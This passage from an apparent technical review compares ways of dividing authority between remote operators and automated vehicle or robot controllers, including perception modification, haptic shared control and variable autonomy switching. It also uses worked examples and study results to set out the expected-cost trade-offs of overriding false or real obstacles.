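| Workload, from 1 (low) to 21 (high) | 4.98 | 6.91 | 6.21 |
| Usability score (higher is better) | 4.94 | 5.26 | 4.81 |
| Time per request | 28.1 s | 33.6 s | 36.3 s |

Overall workload was significantly lower with perception modification than with trajectory guidance (p = 0.042) or waypoints (p = 0.030), although the paper's abstract reports no significant difference. Times did not differ significantly. Usability differed significantly only between trajectory guidance and waypoints. Participants liked waypoints least and ranked the other two about equally.

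Pressing a button is easier than drawing a polygon in a 3D scene, so these results may not apply to Feiler and Diermeyer's version. Nick and colleagues suggest that the workload was lower because participants only had to classify something, not mark a precise position. Participants also never had to watch a car cross an area they had cleared, because the next request arrived three to eight seconds after each answer. The paper does not report how many answers were wrong, the most important figure for deciding whether to give operators this authority.

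Nick and colleagues also recorded where participants looked, but report no gaze results. Participants rated the relevance of each kind of information on a scale from 1 to 7. Every participant gave the front camera view a 7. The side mirrors averaged 5.00, sensor information 2.39 and the map 1.72. The sensor display was static and never showed a fault, so participants had little reason to consult it. In a real control room, however, an operator who relied only on the front view would not notice if the car's sensors contradicted it.

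Feiler (2022), in *Modifizierung der maschinellen Wahrnehmung mittels Teleassistenz*, compared perception modification with direct remote driving. He trained participants to use both and measured their mental load with a questionnaire and physiological signals such as skin conductance. According to Brecht and colleagues, participants had a lower mental load with perception modification. Feiler had also expected perception modification to save time because the operator can return control while the car is still moving, whereas he assumed the car would have to stop first after direct driving.

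Feiler cites an experiment by Walch as a guide to how long the classification itself takes. People sitting inside an automated vehicle took an average of 4.0 or 5.4 seconds, depending on the input method, to classify a road sign or traffic light that the software could not interpret. The Karlsruhe participants took 28 seconds to choose between three buttons. The tasks differed, but the gap suggests that a remote operator spends most of the time working out what is happening in an unfamiliar scene.

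Brecht and colleagues in Munich asked which methods suit which problems. Eight experts from universities and companies rated six methods for five situations. The table gives some of their rankings, with 1 as the best. The last two columns are averages over all five situations. "Collaborative planning" covers methods in which the vehicle proposes a path for the operator to accept, including the method of Le Large and colleagues.

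| Method | False obstacle | Construction site | Risk if the operator makes a mistake | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Shared control | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Trajectory guidance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Waypoint guidance | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Collaborative planning | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Perception modification | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The experts ranked shared control last for the false obstacle caused by bad weather on a one-way street, which fits the main objection to controller authority. They ranked perception modification first for that scenario, but last for an unmapped construction site and for a left turn through busy oncoming traffic. Half of them thought it could not solve the left turn at all, because it was unclear what the operator should correct.

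Perception modification ranked last on controllability, which meant how well the operator could judge how critical the situation was and take suitable action. The experts said this was because operators generally cannot adapt a remote-assistance input to a changing situation once they have sent it. Perception modification also ranked only third on risk from operator mistakes, behind two methods in which the vehicle still plans around every obstacle it has detected.

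Perception modification also ranked first for speed, but that ranking depended on a questionable assumption. The experts expected the operator to disconnect as soon as the vehicle had the correction, whereas Feiler and Diermeyer require the operator to watch the marked area. Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that the need for monitoring would affect the ratings, and they leave the question open. The experts had seen only descriptions and simulated videos of the six methods and had not used any of them. Diermeyer, who helped to develop perception modification, co-wrote the comparison.

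The experts ranked shared control first overall because it suits so many situations. Perception modification and collaborative planning tied for second. Brecht and colleagues recommend providing all three. They say a system with shared control must let the operator correct or overrule the vehicle's perception while driving, because otherwise it will not handle false obstacles.

### Clearing a real obstacle by mistake

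The most serious argument against operator authority is that an operator using perception modification could mistakenly remove a fallen barrier from the planner's map as easily as a cloud of steam. The controller would then not brake, and the car would drive into the barrier under its own control. Mistakes of this general kind do happen. In Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer led a robotaxi to pass a stopped school bus.

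*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines what happens when a real object briefly disappears from a vehicle's perception. In motorway driving, the vehicle ahead vanished from the data for more than 0.4 seconds and then reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds late. Collisions occurred in 27.3% of runs. These tests involved no operators, and the vehicles were moving much faster than a car creeping away from a standstill, but an operator's correction would last far longer than 0.4 seconds.

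Operators are most likely to make this mistake when they cannot see well. Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026), in *A matter of perspective*, point out that first-person camera views often hide objects and distort the operator's perception of the scene. In *Improving road user perception in adverse weather*, 34 people helped an automated vehicle turn left, sometimes in fog. A display that highlighted other road users reduced collisions, particularly in fog. Participants had evidently overlooked or misjudged some road users without the highlighting.

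Steam creates the same difficulty, because an operator can identify it correctly and still not see a person standing behind it. Feiler and Diermeyer's own rule is that the operator should not clear a partly hidden area. The method is therefore unsuitable for dense steam, even though they cite steaming gully covers as an example to justify it. The operator would have to wait for a gap in the steam or use another sensor.

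Supporters of operator authority can reply that the operator has time to look, sees the proposed path before the car moves and can cancel the correction afterwards. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how the expected harm from a collision compares with the harm from leaving the car where it is. Designers can reduce that risk by limiting where, for how long and how fast the car may drive when it relies on the operator's judgement.

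### Safeguards

Limiting the operator's correction to a bounded area protects everything outside that area. Feiler and Diermeyer tested this with a false obstacle 1 m in front of a real object. In Le Large and colleagues' method, the new θ_stop is the boundary and limits how far along the road the car may drive. Neither boundary helps if a real obstacle is inside the area the operator has cleared, which must be at least as wide as the car.

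Making corrections expire would prevent an old one from hiding a new obstacle. Brecht and colleagues say that research is still needed on how long a correction should remain valid. In Feiler and Diermeyer's system the operator withdraws the polygon, and in Le Large and colleagues' system the changed limit lasts until the operator hands back control. Neither group tested an automatic time limit. A badly chosen time limit could bring a false obstacle back while the car was driving through it and cause a sudden stop. Ending the correction once the car had left the marked area would make more sense. Le Large and colleagues plan to study what should happen when the surroundings change after the operator has responded.

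Low speed gives the operator time to react. Feiler and Diermeyer recommend a speed limit while the car is using corrected data, but they neither suggest a figure nor report a test of one. Suppose that a pedestrian steps into the marked area, the operator needs 1.5 seconds to react, the total delay is half a second and the car brakes at 4 m/s². The distance the car travels before stopping is

d = v(1.5 + 0.5) + v²/(2 × 4).

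| Speed | Distance before the car stops |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2.1 m |
| 2 m/s | 4.5 m |
| 5 m/s | 13.1 m |

At 5 m/s, the operator could not stop the car for somebody who stepped out 10 m ahead. At 2 m/s, the car would stop well short of that person, but somebody 3 m ahead would still be in danger. Most of the stopping distance comes from the operator's reaction time and the delay, so better brakes would help very little at these speeds.

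A second sensor could check the operator's decision before the car moves, if it responds to the object differently from the first. The shuttle's cameras and lidar both detected the steam, so their agreement would not have shown that the obstacle was solid. Radar passes through steam much more easily and could help reveal a solid object behind it.

Software can also recheck the same data. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system that runs a second detector on parts of an image that could affect the vehicle's next action. In one example from recorded driving data, the first detector drew an oversized box around some distant vehicles, which would have caused hard braking. The second check replaced it with a separate box for each vehicle, which removed the need to brake. In another example, the first detector missed a car parked partly in the lane with a person at its open boot, and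 the second check found it. A system like this could resolve some false obstacles before the car calls an operator, and could warn an operator who is about to clear a real one. The published examples cover only the automated check, not its use to verify an operator's decision.

The last safeguard is a stop that works throughout the manoeuvre, as in Le Large and colleagues' system, where the operator can interrupt the drive at any moment. The operator's station also sends its approval continuously, to avoid problems caused by connection errors. This would allow the car to stop if the signal were lost, although they do not report testing this. Both their simulations and Feiler and Diermeyer's included real obstacles, but the operators recognised them, so neither group tested whether a stop, or any other safeguard, would prevent a collision after a mistaken approval.

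An operator who has mistaken a barrier for something harmless has no reason to press the stop button, so the car would also need an automatic emergency brake. The brake would need its own evidence, for example from a radar or a contact sensor, because the corrected map would make it ignore the barrier too and the original map would make it stop for the steam again. It would also need the power to stop the car against the operator's instructions, so the operator would no longer have complete final authority.

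## The case for shared or traded authority

An emergency brake that can override the operator to stop the car already divides authority between the operator and the controller. Supporters of shared or traded authority would divide it throughout the drive, because the two tend to make different mistakes and each could correct some of the other's.

If an operator misses 5% of obstacles, a controller misses 4%, and their misses are unrelated, together they would miss only 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2%. Real teams will do worse, partly because fog can hide the same object from both. Whichever one notices the obstacle must also get control of the robot in time, and most of the research addresses that problem.

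Under shared authority, the operator and the controller have control at the same time. Under traded authority, only one of them has control at any moment, and control can pass between them during the drive.

### Haptic shared control

Haptic shared control works through touch. The operator holds a steering wheel or joystick, and a motor turns it towards the angle that the controller has calculated. In its simplest form the motor behaves like a spring:

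τ = k(θ_c − θ).

Here τ is the motor's torque, θ_c is the controller's steering angle, θ is the wheel's actual angle and k is the stiffness of the spring. If the operator agrees with the controller, the wheel is already near θ_c and the motor hardly pushes. If they disagree, the operator feels the wheel pull toward θ_c. The operator can relax their hands to let the controller steer, or grip more firmly to override it. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, compare this to two people moving a piece of furniture together.

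A designer can limit the system's torque so that the human can always overpower it. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems*, a 2022 simulation study, sets the limit at 5 newton metres. On a wheel 38 cm across, that is about 26 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a 2.7 kg bag.

The weighted average that Sambhus and colleagues used on their four-legged robot also combined two commands, but in software, so the operator could not feel the disagreement between them. A wheel that only vibrates as a warning doesn't share control, because it leaves all the steering to the operator.

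If the controller tries to steer around a plastic bag, an operator who recognises the bag can hold the wheel straight until the robot has passed it. The override ends when the operator stops applying force, so it cannot be left on by accident, unlike a forgotten polygon on a map. Like other overrides, it works equally well when the controller's judgement is correct. If the controller has stopped the robot instead of steering it, force on the wheel has no effect, and the operator would need a similar way to resist the controller's choice of speed.

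### Three schemes compared

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues tested how well a driver and an automated system together avoid obstacles that only one of them can detect. Eleven people steered a simulated military vehicle along an 850 m road at a constant 10 m/s. Each run lasted about 90 seconds and had ten cylindrical obstacles on the centreline, which came into view 40 m ahead, leaving about four seconds to avoid them. Two of the ten never appeared on the driver's screen. The researchers withheld the positions of another two from the automation, which steered by predictive control. Both the driver and the automation could detect the remaining six.

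Each participant completed three runs under each of three schemes. In Active Safety, the participant drove, and the automation took over steering when it predicted a collision. In Autopilot, the automation drove until the participant pressed a button on the wheel to take over. In Haptic Shared Control, the participant and the automation both steered throughout the run.

| Obstacles hit | Both could detect (198) | Hidden from driver (66) | Hidden from automation (66) | All (330) |
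|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation seizes control | 3 (1.5%) | 19 (28.8%) | 0 (0%) | 22 (6.7%) |
| Driver takes over by button | 5 (2.5%) | 4 (6.1%) | 1 (1.5%) | 10 (3.0%) |
| Haptic shared control | 1 (0.5%) | 3 (4.5%) | 2 (3.0%) | 6 (1.8%) |

In comparison runs, people driving alone and the automation driving alone each hit every obstacle hidden from them, which was 20% of the total, but none that they could detect. Every form of sharing had a much lower collision rate, but the teams hit nine of the 594 obstacles that both partners could detect. Adding a partner therefore prevented many collisions but also caused a few.

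The 28.8% arose because drivers often kept hold of the wheel when the automation swerved to avoid something they could not see, and either hit the obstacle or only just missed it. The automation was supposed to take complete control in this scheme, but its motor could not always overpower the driver's hands. The result is weak evidence against giving a controller final authority over a teleoperated robot, because the operator has no mechanical link to the robot's wheels and the controller can ignore the operator's command.

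Haptic sharing had the fewest hits in total, but the overall difference between the three schemes was not statistically significant (p = 0.398). The schemes differed significantly only for obstacles hidden from the driver, where seizing control led to more hits than either alternative. Haptic sharing and the button differed by four obstacles out of 330.

The button scheme nevertheless ranks worst in the paper's abstract for cases where the automation failed to detect an obstacle, even though drivers hit only one of those 66 obstacles. The ranking is based on how they avoided the other 65. With the button, they left the centreline an average of 8.3 m before the obstacle, which is less than a second away at 10 m/s, compared with 9.7 m under haptic sharing and 11.0 m when they were already driving. They also swerved more widely, with a typical deviation of 3.15 m from the centreline, compared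 with 2.87 m and 2.69 m. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, drivers needed time to realise that the automation had failed and then to press the button. Late, wide swerves leave less room for error on a narrower road, although these 65 all avoided a collision.

The drivers also knew, because the researchers had told them, that in every run the automation would miss two obstacles and they would be unable to see another two. Someone who expects a fault every 45 seconds will watch more closely than someone who has supervised a reliable robot all week. The speed was fixed, so drivers could not brake, and there was no transmission delay. The experiment also had no false obstacles, so it did not test whether a driver would resist automation that steered to avoid an obstacle that was not there.

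### How hard the motor should push

A second experiment from the same university tested something close to a false obstacle. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) put 48 people in a simulator at 60 km/h. A pedestrian, deer or vehicle would suddenly enter the lane, leaving about one second to react, and the automation would steer left around it. The researchers had told participants that it would always do so.

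One group had a weak motor, with a stiffness of 5.96 newton metres per radian, so holding the wheel half a radian (29 degrees) away from the controller's angle took about 3 newton metres of torque. A second group had a motor three times as stiff, so holding the wheel at the same offset took about 9 newton metres. For the third group, the simulator disconnected the driver's wheel from the car during the manoeuvre, giving the automation complete control.

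The automation failed once for each participant, after eight correct interventions. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared. For the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Collisions | Weak motor | Strong motor | Driver disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation steers around a real obstacle | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Automation misses a real obstacle | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
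| Automation swerves for no reason | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Drivers with a weak motor caused collisions by resisting correct manoeuvres, but more of them managed to stop the false ones. Both differences were significant, but the difference when the automation missed an obstacle was not (p = 0.147). Drivers with the strong motor said they had recognised the false swerve but could not overpower it in time, so their ability to override the automation in principle was of little use.

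These figures allow a rough estimate of when a human override is worth having. Let f be the proportion of interventions that are false. The chance of a collision is then f with the driver disconnected, and

0.227(1 − f) + 0.375f

with the weak motor. The two are equal when f is about 0.27. If fewer than about 27% of the interventions are false, disconnecting the driver causes fewer collisions, and above that the weak motor does. The strong motor is never the best of the three, because it gives up most of the driver's ability to correct a false swerve without removing all of the driver's interference.

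With only eight false swerves per group, the true threshold could be far from 27%. The calculation also leaves out cases where the system missed an obstacle, and in those cases the weak motor had the fewest collisions. The threshold would be higher for a controller that can only brake, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a swerve into traffic. A slow robot gives its operator more than one second to react, which should make even a strong motor easier to override.

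*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving*, a 2017 simulation study, reached a similar result for missed obstacles using a mathematical model of a driver. When the automation had more authority, the simulated driver needed more effort to leave the automation's path and was worse at avoiding the obstacle.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest varying the motor's strength, so that it pushes hard when the automation's confidence is high and gently when it is low. This would help with doubtful detections but make things worse when the detector is confident and wrong, for example when camera and lidar both register the same cloud of steam as an obstacle.

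*Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, another simulation study from 2020, varies the automation's authority according to the driver's steering instead. The automation yields if the driver's command is strong enough to avoid the obstacle, and steers around the obstacle if the command is too weak. In these simulations the driver and the automation had both detected the obstacle, and they differed at most over which side to pass it on. If an operator steered straight ahead because the obstacle was only steam, a system like this might treat the lack of steering as a failure to react.

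### Guidance forces in teleoperation

Two master's theses from Delft University of Technology tested haptic sharing in simplified versions of teleoperation tasks. In Wang (2014), *Haptic Shared Control in Deep Sea Mining*, twelve students drove a simulated 16-tonne crawler along a set path on the seabed, with one joystick for each track. The crawler's controller had the path but could not detect the twelve ditches along it. Each ditch appeared on the screen seven seconds before the crawler would reach it. The students drove in three modes: by hand, with haptic guidance, and in a supervisory mode in which the crawler drove itself until they pulled back a joystick.

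Both forms of automation kept the crawler closer to the path. The typical error was 0.45 m by hand, 0.35 m with haptic guidance and 0.22 m under supervision. However, students hit more of the ditches with automation (25.7% with haptic guidance and 18.8% under supervision) than by hand (14.6%), though these differences were not significant.

The simulator may explain part of the high figure for haptic guidance. It placed each ditch a fixed time ahead instead of a fixed distance, and the guidance encouraged students to drive more slowly. At 0.8 m/s a ditch appeared 5.6 m ahead, compared with 7 m at 1 m/s, so students with guidance had less room to turn. In nine of their collisions they reacted before impact but too late to avoid the ditch even with the sharpest turn, compared with one collision by hand. Average reaction time was significantly longer under supervision than by hand (1.55 seconds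 compared with 1.27), but not significantly longer with guidance.

The haptic guidance also kept pulling the joysticks back towards the path while operators were trying to steer around a ditch, and Wang suspects that this made some of them hesitate. He proposes weakening the guidance or switching it off when the operator resists. His conclusion that haptic sharing keeps operators alert relies mainly on a separate test in which the tracks lost grip without warning. In that test, students strayed significantly further from the path under supervision than by hand, but the difference between supervision and haptic guidance was not significant, and each group had only four people.

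Operators can also disagree with the guidance when there is no obstacle. In de Jonge (2012), *The Effect of Online Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control*, twelve people repeatedly moved the handle of a telemanipulator around a narrow course, as if carrying a nuclear fuel rod. The guidance pulled the handle towards either the middle of the course or the path that person had taken earlier without help.

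In half of the trials, the guided path also changed from lap to lap. If the participant strayed at least 2.5 mm from a point on the path, the software moved that point a fifth of the way towards the participant's position. It never moved the path within 2.5 mm of a wall. Adapting the path reduced the average guidance force by about a third, from 0.20 to 0.14 newtons for the path along the middle, without changing speed or the number of errors. Starting from the person's own recorded path did not reduce the force. De Jonge attributes this to people moving faster with guidance and then preferring to take some corners differently.

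This kind of adaptation needs many laps, so it cannot resolve a single disagreement over whether a cloud of steam is an obstacle. For unexpected obstacles, de Jonge refers to earlier systems that weaken or switch off the guidance when the operator pushes against it. One of them, by Li and Okamura, improved performance on a tracking task with obstacles compared with both constant guidance and no guidance. Such systems rely on the operator having a good reason to push, but the drivers who held on to the wheel in front of obstacles they could not see had no good reason to do so.

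### Switching the level of autonomy

Traded authority avoids this conflict by giving control to one side at a time. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a study of a robot with two levels of autonomy. At one level, the operator drives with a joypad; at the other, the robot drives itself to a point the operator has chosen. In a human-initiative system, only the operator can switch between the levels. In a mixed-initiative system, software can switch too, and each side can reverse the other's decision.

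Their switching software monitors progress. A planner calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal, using a map without any unexpected obstacles. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error e_t, and then smooths it so that a brief pause does not cause a switch:

E_t = 0.06e_t + 0.94E_{t−1}.

When the smoothed error reaches about 0.07 m/s, the software takes control from whoever has it. In a small pilot, a version with this fixed threshold switched control far too often. Chiou and colleagues replaced the threshold with more gradual rules and added an exception for when the robot is reversing, because whoever is driving is probably trying to free it.

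If the robot is driving itself and stops for steam that is not on the planner's map, the error rises to its maximum of 0.1 m/s. With the fixed threshold, the smoothed error would pass 0.07 after 20 updates, and the operator would get control without asking. But if the operator had stopped the robot for a person, who is not on the map either, the same rule would hand control to the robot's own navigation. If the navigation had also failed to detect the person, the robot would drive on unless the operator switched back in time. Lack of progress is evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the operator or the robot has misjudged the obstacle.

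In a simulated disaster, mixed initiative led to better navigation and a lower workload than leaving all switching to the operator. Operators also did better at a second task they performed while driving. An experiment with a real robot was less successful. Chiou and colleagues identified two main problems: the software took too little of the situation into account, and it competed with the operator for control.

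Instead of mixed initiative, a system can let only one side decide when to switch. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, a 2025 study in a simulated office, compared switching by the operator with switching by the robot. When the robot decided, the work was more efficient and the operator's workload was lower, but operators were less aware of the situation than when they decided themselves. That is a serious disadvantage if the robot hands over because of a doubtful obstacle, since the operator then has to judge a scene they have not been following.

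### Conflicts for control

A conflict for control occurs when the software switches the level of autonomy and the operator switches it back. One remedy is to give the software information about the operator. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) tested a switcher that took account of the operator's state and intentions in a simulated disaster. This switcher produced fewer conflicts and collisions than a progress-based switcher.

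Another remedy is to switch control modes before the robot gets into difficulty. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, divided a robot's route into sections, some with uneven ground or noise in the laser scanner. For each section, the software looked up how well the robot was likely to perform under manual and autonomous control, and chose the better mode. Fifteen people drove a simulated robot with this predictive switcher and with the progress-based one while comparing pairs of rotated shapes on another screen, but a technical error left usable data from only 14.

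| Average per run | Progress-based switching | Predictive switching |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts counted by the experimenter | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Conflicts reported by the operator | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Time to finish | 171 s | 178 s |
| Time under manual control | 36% | 45% |
| Response time on the second task | 7.9 s | 10.4 s |

All of these differences were significant except the difference in finishing time. Nine of the 14 preferred the predictive switcher. The extra manual driving probably slowed responses on the second task. The comparison favoured the predictive switcher because the researchers had programmed in the kind of difficulty each section contained. On a real robot, the software would have to detect the difficulty itself, and it could misjudge uneven ground just as a controller can misjudge an obstacle.

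Participants knew that they and the software had equal authority and that they might have to override it. The experimenter counted a conflict whenever a participant reversed the software's switch within two seconds, which measures disagreement but not who was right. One participant preferred the progress-based switcher because its "silly mistakes" were easy to spot and correct, whereas the predictive one might make "smarter mistakes that are harder to detect". Ramesh and colleagues did not report how often participants accepted a switch that they should have reversed, so some switches that caused no conflict may have been mistakes that nobody noticed.

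## When an override is better than the controller's judgement

However a system divides authority, an operator who can overrule the controller has to decide when to do so. Suppose a robot has stopped because the controller reports an obstacle. Let p be the probability that the obstacle is real, given everything the operator knows, including the controller's report. Let C be the cost of hitting a real obstacle and D the cost of staying stopped in front of a false one. Sending the robot on has an expected cost of pC, and leaving it where it is has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. The operator should therefore override to proceed only if

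pC < (1 − p)D,

or, rearranged,

p < D/(C + D).

If a collision is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the operator should proceed only when the chance of a real obstacle is below 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the limit is 10%. The operator of a small indoor robot that might nudge a cardboard box can therefore accept a much higher chance of a real obstacle than the operator of a car that might hit a person.

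The same limit applies to an override to avoid, so when the controller reports nothing, the operator should stop the robot if p is above D/(C + D). If a collision is as bad as 99 stops, a 1% suspicion of an obstacle is enough to justify stopping, while going on requires 99% certainty that the path is clear.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected-value analysis to decide whether a person or an automated system should detect failures. Their method needs the rates at which each one misses failures and raises false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. A designer can use the same reasoning to decide whether to allow overrides at all. Let r be the share of stops that are for real obstacles, m the share of real obstacles the operator wrongly clears, and g the share of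 false obstacles the operator correctly clears. Compared with leaving every robot stopped, overriding pays if

C/D < (1 − r)g/(rm).

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. For example, a designer who wanted above all to rule out the worst outcome might forbid every override that tells a robot to proceed, and accept that some robots will be stranded.

### A worked example

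This example uses invented figures. Out of 1,000 stops, 200 are for real obstacles and 800 are for false ones. The operator judges the path clear in 90% of the false cases, but also in 5% of the real ones.

| | Operator sends the robot on | Operator leaves it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 800 false obstacles | 720 robots freed | 80 needless stops |
| 200 real obstacles | 10 collisions | 190 correct stops |

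An operator who is right in 720 of 730 overrides prevents 720 needless stops but causes ten collisions. The overrides are worthwhile only if a collision does less harm than 72 needless stops. If a collision does as much harm as 100 stops, the overrides do more harm than good, even though 98.6% of them are correct.

The break-even cost is very sensitive to how often the operator clears a real obstacle:

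| Real obstacles wrongly cleared | Robots freed | Collisions | Break-even cost of a collision, in needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 | 2 | 360 |
| 5% | 720 | 10 | 72 |
| 10% | 720 | 20 | 36 |
| 20% | 720 | 40 | 18 |

Getting better at recognising false obstacles helps much less. If an operator cleared all 800 of them and the error rate on real obstacles stayed at 5%, the break-even cost would rise only from 72 to 80. The result also depends on the share of stops for real obstacles, which is one in five here.

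Operators can avoid clearing some real obstacles by mistake if they clear only the most obvious false ones. Suppose a more cautious operator clears 60% of the false obstacles and 1% of the real ones. That frees 480 robots and causes two collisions. This operator leaves 240 more robots stopped than the bolder one but prevents eight collisions, so caution is better whenever a collision is worse than 30 unnecessary stops.

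The average harm from a collision can be misleading if a few collisions are much worse than the rest. If nine out of ten collisions are with cardboard boxes and are each as bad as ten stops, while the tenth is with a person and is as bad as 10,000 stops, the average is 1,009 stops. An operator who cannot tell whether a shape in the steam is a bin or somebody crouching has to allow for a person, even if a bin is much more likely.

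### Failing on the same scenes

The operator's average error rate can also hide large differences between scenes. Suppose half of the 1,000 stops happen in clear air and half in fog, with the same mix of real and false obstacles in each.

| | Clear air | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False obstacles cleared | 392 of 400 | 328 of 400 | 720 of 800 |
| Real obstacles cleared | 1 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 10 of 200 |
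| Break-even cost of a collision | 392 stops | 36 stops | 72 stops |

The totals are the same as before. But if one collision is as bad as 50 stops, the operator should override in clear air and not in fog, even though someone looking only at the total would conclude that overriding is always better.

A controller is likely to request help most often where its sensors perform poorly. If 900 of the 1,000 stops happened in fog, the same operator would free about 669 robots and cause about 16 collisions, and the break-even point would fall to 41. A test with equal numbers of clear and foggy scenes would therefore overstate how worthwhile overriding is in service.

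The operator is also a weaker backup for missed obstacles when the same conditions cause both the operator and the controller to miss them. The earlier figure of 0.2% of obstacles missed by both applies only when their errors are unrelated. If the controller missed 4% of obstacles because of fog or darkness, and the operator overlooked half of those, both would miss 2% of obstacles.

Some evidence of shared failures comes from search missions with ground robots in Australia. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran twelve 30-minute missions on a course with ramps, stairs, barriers and dark areas. Each mission had 16 objects to find, such as helmets, ropes and a dummy survivor. In six missions an expert operator could redirect or drive the robots, and in the other six the robots explored alone. The human-robot teams found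 90 of 96 objects (94%), and the robots alone found 81 (84%).

Robinson and colleagues compared matching missions by robots alone and by robots teamed with an operator. In four instances both missed the same objects, in three only the robots alone missed something, and in one only the team did. Adding an operator therefore prevented some misses but not others. The comparison was about finding objects, not avoiding them, and only two operators took part. Both kinds of mission used the same detection software, which may explain some of the shared misses.

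The missions also show the value of having an operator screen out false detections. Robinson and colleagues' detectors could find enough objects in unfamiliar surroundings only with a high false-alarm rate. In both kinds of mission, the operator checked the picture and map position of each detection before submitting it. In four earlier hour-long runs, the operator filtered out most of the false reports and drove the robots by hand for only 8.65 minutes in total.

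### The time limit on an override to avoid

When an operator overrides the controller to avoid an obstacle, the override must be correct and also early enough for the moving robot to stop in time. The formula for stopping distance is the same as in the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping into a cleared area. Suppose the operator can see 40 m ahead, delay and reaction take 1.8 seconds, and the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s².

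| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 18.0 m | 12.5 m | 30.5 m | Stops with 9.5 m to spare |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 27.0 m | 28.1 m | 55.1 m | Hits the obstacle at 11 m/s |

This operator could prevent the collision at speeds up to about 12 m/s, or 8.7 m/s in fog that limits the view to 25 m. A controller that reacted in 0.2 seconds could stop the vehicle from 15 m/s in about 31 m, but only if it detected the obstacle. A designer who relies on the operator to catch obstacles the controller misses therefore has to limit the vehicle to speeds from which the operator can stop it in time.

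The 1.8 seconds also depends on the operator watching the right part of the picture. If the operator looks away for one second, the vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs 40.5 m and no longer stops in time.

Delays in real vehicles vary from moment to moment. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) compares an operator's steering commands with the vehicle's response over about 250 seconds of driving. The delay was low overall but reached 750 milliseconds, including the time the steering mechanism needed. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, the vehicle travels about 4.2 m in 750 milliseconds.

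Varga and Haidegger (2026), in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, argue that 5G networks can meet the requirements of most teleoperation under favourable conditions, and that operators' awareness, workload and skill are increasingly what limits performance. They say remote driving requires delays of under 100 milliseconds for data from the vehicle and under 20 milliseconds for commands to it. They still list rare, long delays as one of the main problems in remote driving.

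The stopping formula partly supports their argument. At 10 m/s, cutting the network delay by a tenth of a second shortens the stopping distance by 1 m, while an operator noticing the obstacle half a second sooner shortens it by 5 m. But a rare long delay matters a great deal if it happens just as someone steps into the road. A faster network also would not reduce the steering mechanism's share of the 750 milliseconds.

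Varga and Haidegger's own experiment is weaker evidence. Five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a bent wire, with a round-trip delay below 20 milliseconds. Performance still varied strongly with experience. Force feedback generally helped experienced users but added to the mental load on novices, who struggled to interpret it. The experiment did not test a slower connection, so it does not show that skill matters more than delay.

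### What a remote operator can judge

In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), 57.9% of the participating remote drivers called braking challenging, more than any other part of the job. They blamed the limited physical feedback and the difficulty of judging distance and speed on a screen.

Drivers with less than 200 km of remote driving said they slowed down and braked early. Those with 1,000 to 1,500 km said they anticipated the need to brake or used visual aids, such as a display of the stopping distance, and those with more than 3,000 km said braking had become second nature. These self-reports don't establish how accurately anyone stopped.

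Weather makes the task harder. *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up to the foggy left-turn experiment described earlier. In it, 37 people at the German Aerospace Center were asked to help a simulated shuttle turn left at a junction because a signal failure had left it unable to decide for itself. Participants watched the oncoming traffic, waited for a gap and pressed a button to start the turn. Each did this 24 times, with and without fog, from three camera positions, and with and without boxes drawn around the other road users.

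| Average | Clear air | Fog, no boxes | Fog, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision score | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Distance to the nearest oncoming car at the start of the turn | 27.0 m | 18.8 m | 26.3 m |

The clear-air figures combine turns with and without boxes. Individual collision scores reached 1.5, so an average of 0.41 does not mean 41% of turns ended in a collision. The oncoming cars drove at 40 km/h, so a car 18.8 m away would arrive in 1.7 seconds.

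Participants did not take significantly longer to decide in fog, although they could let a gap pass and wait for another. Under the expected-cost rule, they should have demanded stronger evidence when they could see less. They took longer with the boxes (28.3 seconds) than without them (23.5 seconds). Schrank and colleagues suggest that participants may have been checking more carefully, or that the boxes took time to process. They also report that quicker decisions were associated with more collisions, and recommend giving remote assistants as much time as they need.

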